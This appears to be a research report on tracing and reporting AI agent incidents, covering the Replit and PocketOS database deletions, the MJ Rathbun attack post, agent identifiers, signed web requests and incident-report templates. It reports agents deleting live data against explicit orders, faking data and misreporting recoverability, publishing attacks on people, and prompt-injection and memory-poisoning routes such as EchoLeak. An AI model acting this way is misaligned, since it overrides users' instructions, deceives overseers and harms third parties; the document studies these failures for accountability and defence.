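A single sound case can refute the claim that agents never do something, whoever ran the agent. The MJ Rathbun case, for example, is good evidence that an agent can research and publish an attack on a named person. It is weaker evidence that agents retaliate unprompted, because the operator may have ordered the attack.

Protecting a website takes even less information. Its owner can delete a post, block an account or cancel a stolen key without knowing whether an agent or a person caused the trouble. The protection may not last, though. The agents on DseWiki made thousands more edits after the moderator removed their first posts. If he had known whose agents they were, he could have asked OpenAI to stop them.

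Even tracing every published incident would not give a failure rate, which also requires the number of runs. Kumar and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a voluntary reporting system and says that its reports cannot show how often incidents happen overall or establish a stable trend. Aviation incident reports still reveal root causes and patterns, according to Ezell and colleagues. Aviation investigators have an advantage, though, because a pilot who files a report knows which aircraft she was flying.

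### Designing tests

A test designer can recreate the situation from an incident without knowing whose agent was involved. For example, she could give agents running on different models a blog and MJ Rathbun's published personality file, reject their code, and see which ones retaliate.

Incidents can also show what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection attacks. Each test gives an agent an ordinary request, such as looking up reviews on a telemedicine site, and hides an attacker's instruction in the text the agent retrieves. The 1,054 tests pair each of 17 requests with each of 62 attacks, 32 of which try to steal data.

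The registry sorts incidents by attack surface, the part of a system directly involved, such as a browser agent or an agent's stored memory. InjecAgent covers three of the twelve surfaces. Kumar and colleagues matched 434 of its tests to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to programming agents. An attacker triggers every test, but the registry includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. These failures include destructive shell commands and posts that nobody had told the agent to publish.

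The comparison is a little unfair because InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack. The match with three surfaces is also an analogy, since the tests run in a generic framework instead of real products. Only 38 of the 92 failures involve a generative AI system that acted itself, but those 38 are enough to show that an agent could pass every InjecAgent test without anyone having checked whether it deletes things by accident.

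Other researchers had begun to fill this gap before Kumar and colleagues closed their registry in September 2026. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes how small changes to harmless requests can lead agents that operate a computer to do damage. In 100 of the changes (22.9 per cent), the new wording stressed a clean or tidy result, which encouraged agents to delete or reset things. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) includes only requests that a well-meaning user might plausibly make, so it allows "Prepare the directory for a clean run" but not an explicit order to delete every file in the directory.

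None of these tests requires knowing who operated an earlier agent. But tests based on incident reports can still leave out accidents. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) draws on reports of failures in deployed agents, yet its definition of a threat covers only users who request prohibited actions and adversaries who plant misleading material.

### The Replit deletion

Correcting a product takes more information than designing a test, and in the Replit case much of that information was public from the start. Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds software from plain-English requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours building an app with it and posted about his progress. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when he complained that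 the agent was hiding faults behind fake data and reports.

The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, but SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. In screenshots described in heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had run the command "npm run db:push".

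That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent was wrong about other things. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). The AI-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless calls the loss permanent. The lasting damage was small because the app was only a demonstration, although its data was real.

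Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July. One database had served for previews, testing and live use, so the company began automatically giving each app separate development and production databases. According to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*, the change arrived on Monday, apparently 21 July. heise describes it as a beta version that would reach all users over the following weeks.

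Masad also said that the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, and that Replit was fixing this. He promised a planning mode that would not change any code. Both the database separation and the planning mode still seem to be in place. Replit's current documentation tells customers how to check that an app uses its own production database, and Real Python, a site for programmers, describes a plan mode.

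The corrections had limits. A Replit spokesperson, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), said the agent could no longer modify live data "under any circumstance", but warned customers to set their own controls on any outside systems they connected. SaaStr complained there was still no way to enforce a code freeze, a period in which no one may change the code.

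The public learned from the customer which models were probably involved. The Stack reports that Lemkin's project used a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. heise concluded from his posts that he had apparently switched from Opus to Sonnet by the time of the deletion, for reasons of cost and performance. The AI Incident Database's entry title identifies the agent only as "LLM-Driven Replit Agent", and the Replit statements quoted in the press did not name a model. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV, but Replit does not appear to have published one. A customer today might know less than Lemkin did, because Replit can choose a model automatically for each task, according to Real Python.

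This case supports the early-warning claim. A third-party agent failed while the stakes were low, and the maker of its scaffold changed the product within days and linked the change to the failure. However, there is no evidence that such deletions became rarer. The company may also have responded quickly partly because Lemkin had an audience, and a customer without one might have waited longer for an answer from the chief executive.

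### When several causes fit one failure

Replit could limit the damage from a repeat without knowing why the agent ran the command. Once the agent had no access to live data, the same mistake could destroy only a test copy. Ezell and colleagues describe incidents as the result of a chain of causes, and breaking the chain at any point may be enough to prevent one. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking private data, the agent's makers can filter what it reads, or someone can block the page.

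Blocking an action works best when no legitimate task needs it. An agent that is building an app seldom has to wipe live customer data, so Replit could take away its access. But the hobbyist's agent has to be able to forward mail as part of its job. She could approve every message herself, but then she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. A better correction would change how the agent chooses the recipient, and finding that correction requires knowing why it chose the wrong one.

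Suppose the only public report of the Replit case had said that an agent deleted a live database after an order to change nothing. The report would fit at least five causes, each with its own correction:

| Possible cause | Correction | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts drastically when something looks wrong | More training and a new test | The developer |
| The scaffold lost the order or failed to enforce it | Enforce the order in code | The scaffold's maker |
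| The prompt left the agent's authority unclear | Clearer instructions | The operator |
| A database command deletes data too readily | A warning or a refusal on live data | The command's maker |
| Testing and live use shared one database | Separate databases | The hosting service |

Experiments show that the prompt alone can greatly affect how often an agent takes actions its user never authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies such actions on tasks with no attacker, using pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the prompt includes a declaration of consent. Removing the declaration raises Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent. The published statistics imply that 13 of about 76 scenarios changed, all in the same direction. The test is small, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. A developer that saw only the unauthorised action could spend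 months retraining a model when one paragraph in the prompt would have made the difference.

The scaffold and the model matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that one of three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, while two models in the same scaffold differed by as much as 35.6 points on a test of flattery. The tests mostly measured answers to questions rather than what agents did to files, so the effects may differ in size when agents act on files. Still, the results show that an outsider cannot tell which component is to blame from a bad result in one setup alone.

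Similar harm can also have different causes within one kind of agent. In tests of personal assistants, *CONTRA* (2026) found that agents sometimes read a vague instruction in an extreme way and deleted files or messages in bulk without asking. In other runs, a tool failed and the agent made things worse by sending many follow-up e-mails. Agents started by a timer tended not to contact the user for confirmation, so they took harmful actions more often than agents responding to a user. A victim who sees only the e-mails cannot tell whether to ask for clearer instructions, better handling of errors or a rule about unattended runs.

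The tool itself may be at fault. Prisma, which makes database software, writes that when older versions of its product could not manage a database's state, they suggested a command that wiped the database. It also warns that "db push" commands will delete data that no longer fits the database's design. The command in Lemkin's screenshots has a similar name, but the name alone does not prove what the command ran.

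Each party can therefore blame another with some justification. In the Replit case, The Stack noted that the service's introductory documentation explained how to undo the agent's changes, an explanation Lemkin had evidently missed. Replit's spokesperson said that separating the databases had previously been up to the customer. Lemkin's company accepted some blame for assuming they were separate, but it could still point out that the agent had ignored repeated orders.

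Naming those involved does not by itself settle such arguments. In 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups. Posting as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. He could at least direct his complaint at particular companies, which could then check their records. If a report names nobody, developers can reasonably suspect a rival's model, and scaffold-makers can reasonably suspect a careless operator.

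The PocketOS deletion also shows the limit of fixing one product. Replit's separate databases protected Replit's customers but not people who used Cursor with another hosting company. If the two deletions shared a cause in Claude, a change by Anthropic might have helped both groups. To find out whether they did, investigators would need the exact models and prompts and would have to replay both situations.

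When the model, prompt and scaffold are all unknown, an incident can still prove that a kind of failure occurs, help the victim block the route the agent used, and suggest a test. But it gives a developer no sound basis for changing a particular model, and a scaffold-maker can learn little from it beyond which dangerous actions to block. Failure rates can't be calculated either, though this is because the total number of runs is unknown.

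Tests can still lead indirectly to a fix. If a tester recreates the situation and a current model fails, its developer can fix that model even if a different one caused the original harm. This search takes more attempts when facts are missing. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts in one combination of model and scaffold. A tester who knows the combination needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, because 1 − 0.999^3,000 is about 0.95. If she has to test 10 models in 5 scaffolds, with the same number of attempts for each of the 50 combinations, she needs 150,000, and more if she also has to guess the prompt.

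She also needs a situation to recreate. The Replit case supplied one, with a shared database, an order to change nothing and a query that seemed to come back empty. The man who received the hobbyist's private letter has only the letter, not the request, the address book or the earlier messages that led the agent to send it to him.

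## Why are agents' actions hard to trace, and would identifiers help?

Several companies may have records of how the hobbyist's private letter reached the wrong man, but nothing in one company's records identifies the matching entry in another's. Proposed agent identifiers are meant to link those entries. They could help a good deal when honest operators don't know what their agents have done, but much less when operators want to stay anonymous.

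### One request and three sets of records

Suppose the hobbyist asks her OpenClaw agent to find a plumber. The agent posts a question on a local forum and includes a neighbour's phone number from the hobbyist's notes. The neighbour complains to the forum.

Anthropic, which runs her agent's model, could log the time, her account and the text it received and sent, including the notes and the reply containing the command to post. OpenClaw ran that command on her computer, so the post went to the forum without passing through Anthropic's servers. The forum could log the time, her IP address, her account name and the post.

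Only OpenClaw's activity log would contain both Claude's reply and the resulting post. Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that frameworks for building agents already log some actions, but this log is on the hobbyist's computer, where neither company can read it. Without it, an investigator would have to guess that Anthropic was the company to ask, ask while the text still existed, and match Anthropic's records with the forum's by time and wording. Google kept logs for only 72 hours under one of its arrangements for not storing customers' text, so a complaint made a week later would have come too late.

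Matching a model's output to the web request that followed is much easier when one company runs both the model and the computer it uses. ChatGPT Agent works inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI can record both the output and the request.

### What a website can tell about a visitor

The forum's own records are weaker evidence than they look:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
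|---|---|---|
| IP address | The internet connection the request came from | Who or what was using the connection |
| User-agent string | The software the visitor claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
| Access token | That the visitor held a token issued to a particular user or device | Whether the user, her agent or a thief held it |
| Account name | The account that acted | Whether a person or an agent was using it, and which agent |

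A home connection's IP address can change, and several people may share it (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). A cloud company's address is harder to interpret, because the company owns it but rents it to somebody else. The DseWiki edits from Microsoft's cloud posed this problem.

The user-agent string is a line of text in which a program describes itself to a website, for example as a version of Chrome. Any program can send any string. Even an honest agent may identify itself as Chrome, because it runs the same underlying browser and needs pages to display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

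An access token lets a program use a service on somebody's behalf. It is good evidence of whose access the program was using, but only within that service. For example, a forum's token cannot link a post to anything the agent did elsewhere. It also cannot link a sub-agent, a helper that an agent starts for part of a task, to the agent that started it. An account name has similar limits, because several agents can share one, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

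### What the makers of agents disclose

Companies that sell agents could make tracing easier by publishing how their products identify themselves. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked how many do. They selected 30 prominent general-purpose products available at the end of 2025 and recorded 45 fields of information about each from public documents and correspondence with the companies.

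Only seven of the 30 products have a published, stable user-agent string and list of IP addresses, which a website needs to check a visitor's claim to be that agent. Six products send user-agent strings like Chrome's and use home or local connections, so their traffic looks like a person's. An agent that runs in a browser on the user's own computer may look this way without anyone trying to disguise it. Other companies advertise the resemblance. Browser Use, for example, says its agent browses "like a human".

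Staufer and colleagues found 21 products with no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms to businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers, so a furniture shop that builds a sales agent on such a platform decides whether to tell shoppers that it is an agent.

Public information about safety is also sparse. The index has eight safety fields for each product, such as guardrails and outside testing, and 135 of the 240 entries are empty. The share of empty entries is 66 per cent for business platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight.

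These figures measure what companies have documented. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, so a company may have safeguards it has not described or describe safeguards that do not work. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments, so the entries may still have gaps that a company could easily have filled.

Almost all the products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an investigator could begin by asking three companies. This reliance also makes identifying the model more valuable, since a fault in one family of models could affect many products. But nine products, like OpenClaw, let customers choose between providers, so the product's name may not reveal the model.

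### AI traffic that looks like a browser

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbot companies' software does rather than what the companies' documents describe. They set up 20 websites about invented people and businesses, each with ten details that changed from visitor to visitor. One visiting program might read that Alice came from New York, for example, and another that she came from Los Angeles. These details served as canary tokens, pieces of text planted so that their later appearance shows where they came from.

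After two months, Seiden and colleagues asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "New York", its information had probably come from the program that had received "New York". A single match could be a coincidence, so they required at least two. Each detail came from a pool of at least 1,000 values, so the chance of two accidental matches was roughly one in a million.

The method worked for 18 of the chatbots. Six of these (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) returned details that the sites had given only to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Kimi's details had gone to visitors identifying themselves as many different browsers, and Seiden and colleagues suspect that it rotated through them to avoid detection. Several other chatbots, including Claude and Perplexity, returned text that the sites had given to search engines' programs, so a site owner searching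 the site's records for "Claude" would not have found the visit that supplied Claude's answer.

The study covers chatbots looking up information, not agents that post or buy things, and all the queries came from one university's network. It still shows that user-agent strings fail to reveal some AI traffic, even from large companies. Seiden and colleagues could work around this because anyone can question a public chatbot, but a forum owner can't question the hobbyist's agent, which reports only to the hobbyist.

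### Giving each agent an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's continuous session with one system. The model's name alone is not enough to trace an action, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

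The suggested identifier has two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to each instance. It comes with a reference to further information, which Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest should include a description of the system, a list of its past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

The company that runs the model for its users would issue the identifier, and the agent would present it to the websites and other agents it deals with. Those websites and agents could check the identifier before going ahead, record it and pass it to an investigator. A useful check must show that nobody altered the identifier on the way, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and a digital signature can confirm the issuer. To stop other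 agents from using a copy, the issuer must also bind the identifier to the specific messages the agent sends.

The links between instances matter when one agent starts others. In an example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the AI companies and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might have done the same by tracing internet addresses, so identifiers may only save them time.

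The scheme is harder to apply to OpenClaw. When the hobbyist uses Claude through OpenClaw, Anthropic receives a series of separate requests and may not know which belong to one agent. Even if Anthropic issued an identifier, OpenClaw would have to attach it to the forum post, because OpenClaw sends the post. A user can also break the link between two instances by copying text from one to the other.

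An instance identifier does not name the person responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a separate step, identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. The name need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it under set conditions. If GitHub had held a verified name for MJ Rathbun's operator, it could have contacted that person on the first day without giving Scott Shambaugh the name.

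### Signing web requests

Identifiers for instances are still a proposal, but ChatGPT Agent already uses a narrower technique. It signs each web request, which lets the website check that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. No other product in the AI Agent Index signed its requests.

Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google have drafted common rules for such signatures. Whoever runs an agent creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address. The website, or anyone else, can then fetch the public key from that address and check that the signature fits. Only someone with the secret key can produce a signature that passes this check.

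A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is well-behaved or whether its user authorised the request. ChatGPT Agent's signature leads to OpenAI, which would have to look up the customer. A hobbyist could sign with a key at her own address, and the forum would know only that the same party had returned. She could also start again with a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the rules for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

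A signature's value as evidence also depends on what it covers. The draft requires it to cover the website's name, but not the page or the content that the agent sent. If it covers only the name, anyone who captures the request can attach the signature to a different message to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The forum could therefore prove that a keyholder had contacted it that day, but not that the keyholder had posted the phone number. For the forum to prove that, the agent would have to include and sign a digest of the post (a short code computed from its text). The draft allows this but doesn't require it, since most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to sign.

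The rules are still a draft. The current version, dated 1 September 2026, is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Meunier and Major intend it to become a standard, but this version expires on 5 March 2027 and the group can replace it at any time. Signing is voluntary under the draft, and each website decides how to treat agents that don't sign.

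Neither a signature nor an identifier proves which model is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that someone could register an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly switch its model. They propose tying an agent's identity to a key, a responsible person, a fingerprint of the model's files and continuing checks of its behaviour. The fingerprint would be difficult to use with a model like Claude, whose files the hobbyist never receives. The behavioural checks might also mistake a new personality file for a new model, or miss a switch between two models that behave alike. If MJ Rathbun's operator did change models, an ordinary identifier would have stayed the same.

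### Who acted and what led to the act

Even a perfect identifier would show only who acted. Finding out why the agent published the neighbour's number requires a provenance record, which shows what led to the act. It would include the hobbyist's request, the notes that OpenClaw sent with it, Claude's reply and the command that OpenClaw ran. An activity log can be used as a provenance record if it is detailed enough.

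An identifier and a log can each exist without the other. If the post carried a valid identifier but the hobbyist has deleted her log, the forum can find her but may never learn whether the model ignored an instruction or the notes were badly labelled. If the post carried no identifier, nobody knows to ask her for the log that would explain what happened, even if she has kept a complete one.

This difference is especially important when an attacker hijacks an agent. Suppose another forum user had hidden an instruction in a post telling visiting agents to reveal phone numbers. The identifier would correctly lead to the hobbyist's agent, and a hasty investigator would blame her. The provenance record would show the agent reading the hidden instruction just before it published the number.

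An agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent, or a user may start a new agent with an old one's memory. Chan and colleagues suggest that in such cases investigators may also need to combine activity logs from several agents, and to keep them long after an agent has stopped, because some of its effects appear late.

Combining logs requires a rule for deciding when two entries concern the same agent. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026), which is about records in general, describes how a system can record every event accurately while applying an unwritten rule about what counts as the same thing. For example, MJ Rathbun's personality file may have changed over time. One company might treat the agent as the same after each edit, while another might issue a new identifier. Both companies' logs could be correct, but someone searching the second company's logs for the new identifier would find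 none of the agent's earlier behaviour.

*IDs for AI Systems* suggests some rules for when an identifier should stay the same and when it should change. A session that a user saves and reopens should keep its identifier, because its earlier incidents may help explain its later behaviour. A model that somebody has trained further should get a new identifier, with a link to the original. The rules do not cover an agent that rewrites its own personality file.

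### How the remedy works for different operators

Suppose first that the hobbyist switches to an open-weight model on her own computer. No company runs the model for her, so none can issue an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated service that would issue identifiers to such users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Using it would be her choice. A forum might turn her agent away if it had no identifier, but if the agent uses an ordinary browser and her account, the forum may be unable to tell it from her.

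Cloud companies could notice someone running a very large number of agents, since that takes a lot of computing power, but this would not help with one agent at home. If the hobbyist is honest and her software adds an identifier automatically, the neighbour's complaint can still reach her. If she wants to hide, an identifier adds little to the account and internet address the forum already has.

A stolen credential is worse, because the evidence then points to the wrong person. The agents that used other people's keys to collect data from an FBI site left records that led to the keys' owners. If the agents had also obtained the secret signing key, a cryptographic signature would not have prevented this, because the signature would have been valid. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2024 proposal that people who rely too heavily on identifiers could accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise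 to point out the flaw. They advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

A person whose key is stolen can replace it only after she discovers the theft. She would also have to show that her own agent had not acted. Her activity log might help because it would contain no matching command, but an investigator could reasonably ask whether she had deleted one. An independent copy of the log, perhaps held by the company serving her model, would make her answer more convincing.

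Identifiers work best when the firm running the agents complies. Suppose a travel company signs its agents' requests, gives each instance an identifier and keeps the logs. A hotel that receives 300 mistaken bookings can send the company the identifier from one of them. The company can then stop that agent, see what it was doing, and check whether other agents have the same fault. Nobody has to search the web for strange phrases, as the volunteers did after DseWiki.

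The travel company might know which of its agents made the bookings and still need the records of the platform it built them on to find out which model was used. Many businesses build agents on another company's platform, and HubSpot's, for example, chooses the model automatically from OpenAI's range. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

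The benefit therefore depends on which operators adopt identifiers. In the invented example of 1,000 failures, suppose an identifier always reveals that an agent acted and leads to its model and scaffold, while the shares noticed and reported stay the same. The first row gives the original figures:

| Share of failures by agents with identifiers | Noticed | Recognised | Reported | Attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
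| None | 500 | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| One-tenth | 500 | 275 | 55 | 19 |
| Half | 500 | 375 | 75 | 55 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |

Partial adoption could therefore help a lot. If agents with identifiers caused half of the failures, the number attributed would rise from 10 to 55. But careful firms are likely to adopt identifiers first, and their agents may cause a smaller share of failures than their share of all agents. If they caused only a tenth of the failures, the number attributed would rise to 19. In every row, half of the failures go unnoticed, because an identifier on a message helps only people who look at the message.

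### Privacy, spoofing and exclusion

Identifiers could reveal a lot about the people who use agents. If the hobbyist's agent carried the same identifier to her bank, her clinic and the forum, anyone who combined their records could track her across all three, as advertisers do with cookies. A government could demand the list that links identifiers to customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use leaked records to choose valuable targets, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those people's agents visit most.

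One way to protect users' privacy is to limit who learns their names. The forum might receive only proof that a responsible person exists, while an intermediary holds the name. But this makes the intermediary a target for thieves and officials, and somebody has to decide who may ask it for a name. A whistleblower might reasonably distrust this arrangement. Chan and colleagues accept that linking agents to people's identities may be wrong for some uses. The case for doing so is much stronger for an agent that moves large sums of money than for one that only reads public pages.

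Signatures are a better technical defense against spoofing because they are much harder to forge than user-agent strings. However, people may still treat a valid signature as a sign that an agent is trustworthy. Something similar happened with privacy seals for websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that sites with a seal from one certifier, TRUSTe, were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An agent's identifier is most useful for reaching someone after a problem, and a website that relaxes its other checks because an agent has one may be worse off.

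Identifiers might also exclude people. If websites accepted only identifiers from large AI companies, hobbyists who run their own models would have to become those companies' customers or lose access. If identifiers included information about users, websites might turn away whole groups because of crude statistical links with fraud. Issuing identifiers automatically and free of charge would reduce the first problem. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends still giving agents without identifiers access, perhaps with a cap on their number of requests, and limiting any requirement to high-stakes actions such as large payments or contacting people.

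That compromise protects hobbyists but lets evasive operators easily avoid identifying their agents. Supporters can point to HTTPS, the system that encrypts web traffic, which became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned visitors away from sites that lacked it. Websites could apply similar pressure to agents less reliably, because they often cannot tell that a visitor without an identifier is an agent, whereas a browser can always tell when a site lacks HTTPS. A website could instead reward agents that identify themselves, for example by letting them make more requests or giving them simpler pages to use. This would appeal to a travel company whose agents make thousands of bookings, but the hobbyist's agent makes only one post and doesn't need a higher limit.

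## What should a report on an agent incident contain?

A forum that finds out whose agent published a neighbour's phone number still has to know what information to request from the operator, and the operator has to have kept it. Two groups of researchers have listed what an incident report should contain, though a victim could supply very little of the information on either list. Ezell and colleagues published their list, which covers agent incidents in general, in October 2025. In September 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues) proposed one for incidents in which somebody attacks an agent.

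### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back to her working conditions and then to the airline's practices. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors, such as the training data, training method, standing instructions and scaffold, stay the same from one task to the next. Contextual factors are specific to the task and include the wording of the request, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and they result from the other two kinds. "Cognitive" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

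All three kinds could explain why the hobbyist's agent sent a private letter to the wrong man:

| Kind of cause | What might have happened | Records that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenClaw cut the contact list short before sending it to Claude | The scaffold's logs and a list of recent changes to it |
| Contextual | The hobbyist gave only a first name, and two contacts shared it | Her request and the contact list |
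| Cognitive | Claude received enough information to tell the two men apart but overlooked it | Claude's reasoning text and the command it wrote |

The e-mail in her "sent" folder would look the same in every case. According to Ezell and colleagues, the user's request and any retrieved web pages help identify contextual factors, while change logs help identify system factors. The model's reasoning text, its actions and the time of each step can help with all three. That makes them the most valuable records to keep, although the reasoning text doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

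Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted e-mail extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot. Public advisories established that the e-mail contained hidden instructions and that Copilot's filters had missed them. The advisories did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Those two errors might need different fixes. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not judge how thorough the fix was without the activity log, the reasoning text and a record of what Microsoft had changed.

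### What to report and what to keep

Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues divide it into what should go into the report and what the developer or operator should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted copy, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and scaffold, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
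| Model and scaffold | The exact versions, harmless settings and links to public documents | Training and test documents, change logs, and access for replaying the incident |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | The agent's actual use of each tool, the data it got back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

A report should include the state of the agent's tools before it acted, which is easy to overlook. For example, a shopping agent might buy two kettles but log only one, because its user had already put the other in the basket.

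This division works well for a company that trains the model, runs the agent and can answer questions months later, but less well for OpenClaw, whose fullest log is on the hobbyist's computer. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer diagnostic information, as many software makers already do after a crash. OpenAI has a simpler arrangement for its own products. A user who reports a problem can include the conversation's ID, which OpenAI can use to look up the log. OpenClaw could save a similar ID for each request to a model, so the hobbyist would not have to find and copy the right part of a log.

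*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging among several parties. An agent's developers should build logs that include even the plans it rejected. Whoever deploys the agent should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent. The hobbyist who downloaded a free program to sort her mail would have to do both the deployer's and the coordinator's jobs herself, which is a lot to expect.

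### What attacks add to the list

For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, two editors gathered advice from 23 experts in universities and industry. Contributors wrote about their own fields and did not necessarily endorse the rest, so the result is better read as a pool of expert suggestions than as a consensus. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary. It has 17 elements in three groups:

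| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| The agent and the steps that led to the incident | Messages with the user; reasoning text; source and version of outside data; data read and changes written; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy at the time |
| The agent's abilities | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools used, with their inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; the chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
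| Other agents and components | The planned arrangement; the agents that took part; the protocols that coordinated them; the messages between them |

They describe the earlier framework as one for incidents unrelated to security, which understates the overlap. Ezell and colleagues discuss prompt injection throughout and use an attack as their case study. But the newer list adds several things that investigators of an attack would need.

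A report should include a record of what the agent reads from and writes to its memory. Suppose an attacker posts false bank details for the hobbyist's plumber on a web page. Her agent reads the page in March, saves the details as a note, and pays the attacker in May. The log for May shows the agent correctly following its own note, and only the record of the write in March shows where the note came from. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a full copy of any memory the agent can change. For reference material it can't change, a version number is enough.

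The list also separates the autonomy an agent's design allows from the autonomy it exercised. Summer Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her inbox anyway. A report that recorded only her instruction would wrongly describe the agent as supervised. A report also needs separate entries for the tools an agent was permitted to use and the tools it used, because an agent may have permission to use twenty tools but use only two. Researchers similarly found that Android apps often requested more permissions than they used.

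A record of delegation shows who started a task and whose permissions each agent used. Suppose the hobbyist's agent hands a booking to a second agent, which hands the payment to a third, and the money goes missing. The error might have come from the hobbyist's request, the second agent's message or a malicious tool, even though the third agent appears to be at fault. Investigators also need to know whether the third agent used the hobbyist's bank login or an account of its own, because if it used her login, the bank's records will show only her.

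Messages between agents matter because agents that each work as intended may still fail in combination, and because one agent can pass a malicious instruction to the next. These messages can be hard to put in order. If one computer's clock is two minutes slow, a reply sent from it may appear to come before the question.

Some of the 17 elements would need careful handling. A report that contained a working authentication token would give every reader the agent's access, so it would be safer to record which token the agent used without copying it. Raw records can also be unhelpful without context. For example, an investigator can't tell what a click at a given point on the page did unless the log also shows that the "approve" button was there.

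### A form for the MJ Rathbun case

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for reporting AI incidents of every sort. It allows for an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one number, so people can report an incident before they have all the facts. Dates and numbers of people affected can be marked "known", "estimated" or "unknown". But the fields for the model's name and version have no "unknown" box and carry an asterisk, which usually means an answer is required, so Scott Shambaugh could not have completed them. The fields for the reporter's first name and surname also have asterisks, which would have put off MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator.

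The form below combines the main elements of both research groups' lists. It shows what the public knows about the attack and who could supply each answer if everyone had kept their records. "Part" means a party would have some of the answer or could make an informed guess.

| Field | Public answer | Victim | GitHub | Operator | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and time | Attack published early on 11 February 2026, after Shambaugh closed code change 31132 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
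| Harm | False claims about a named person; hours spent replying | Yes | No | No | No |
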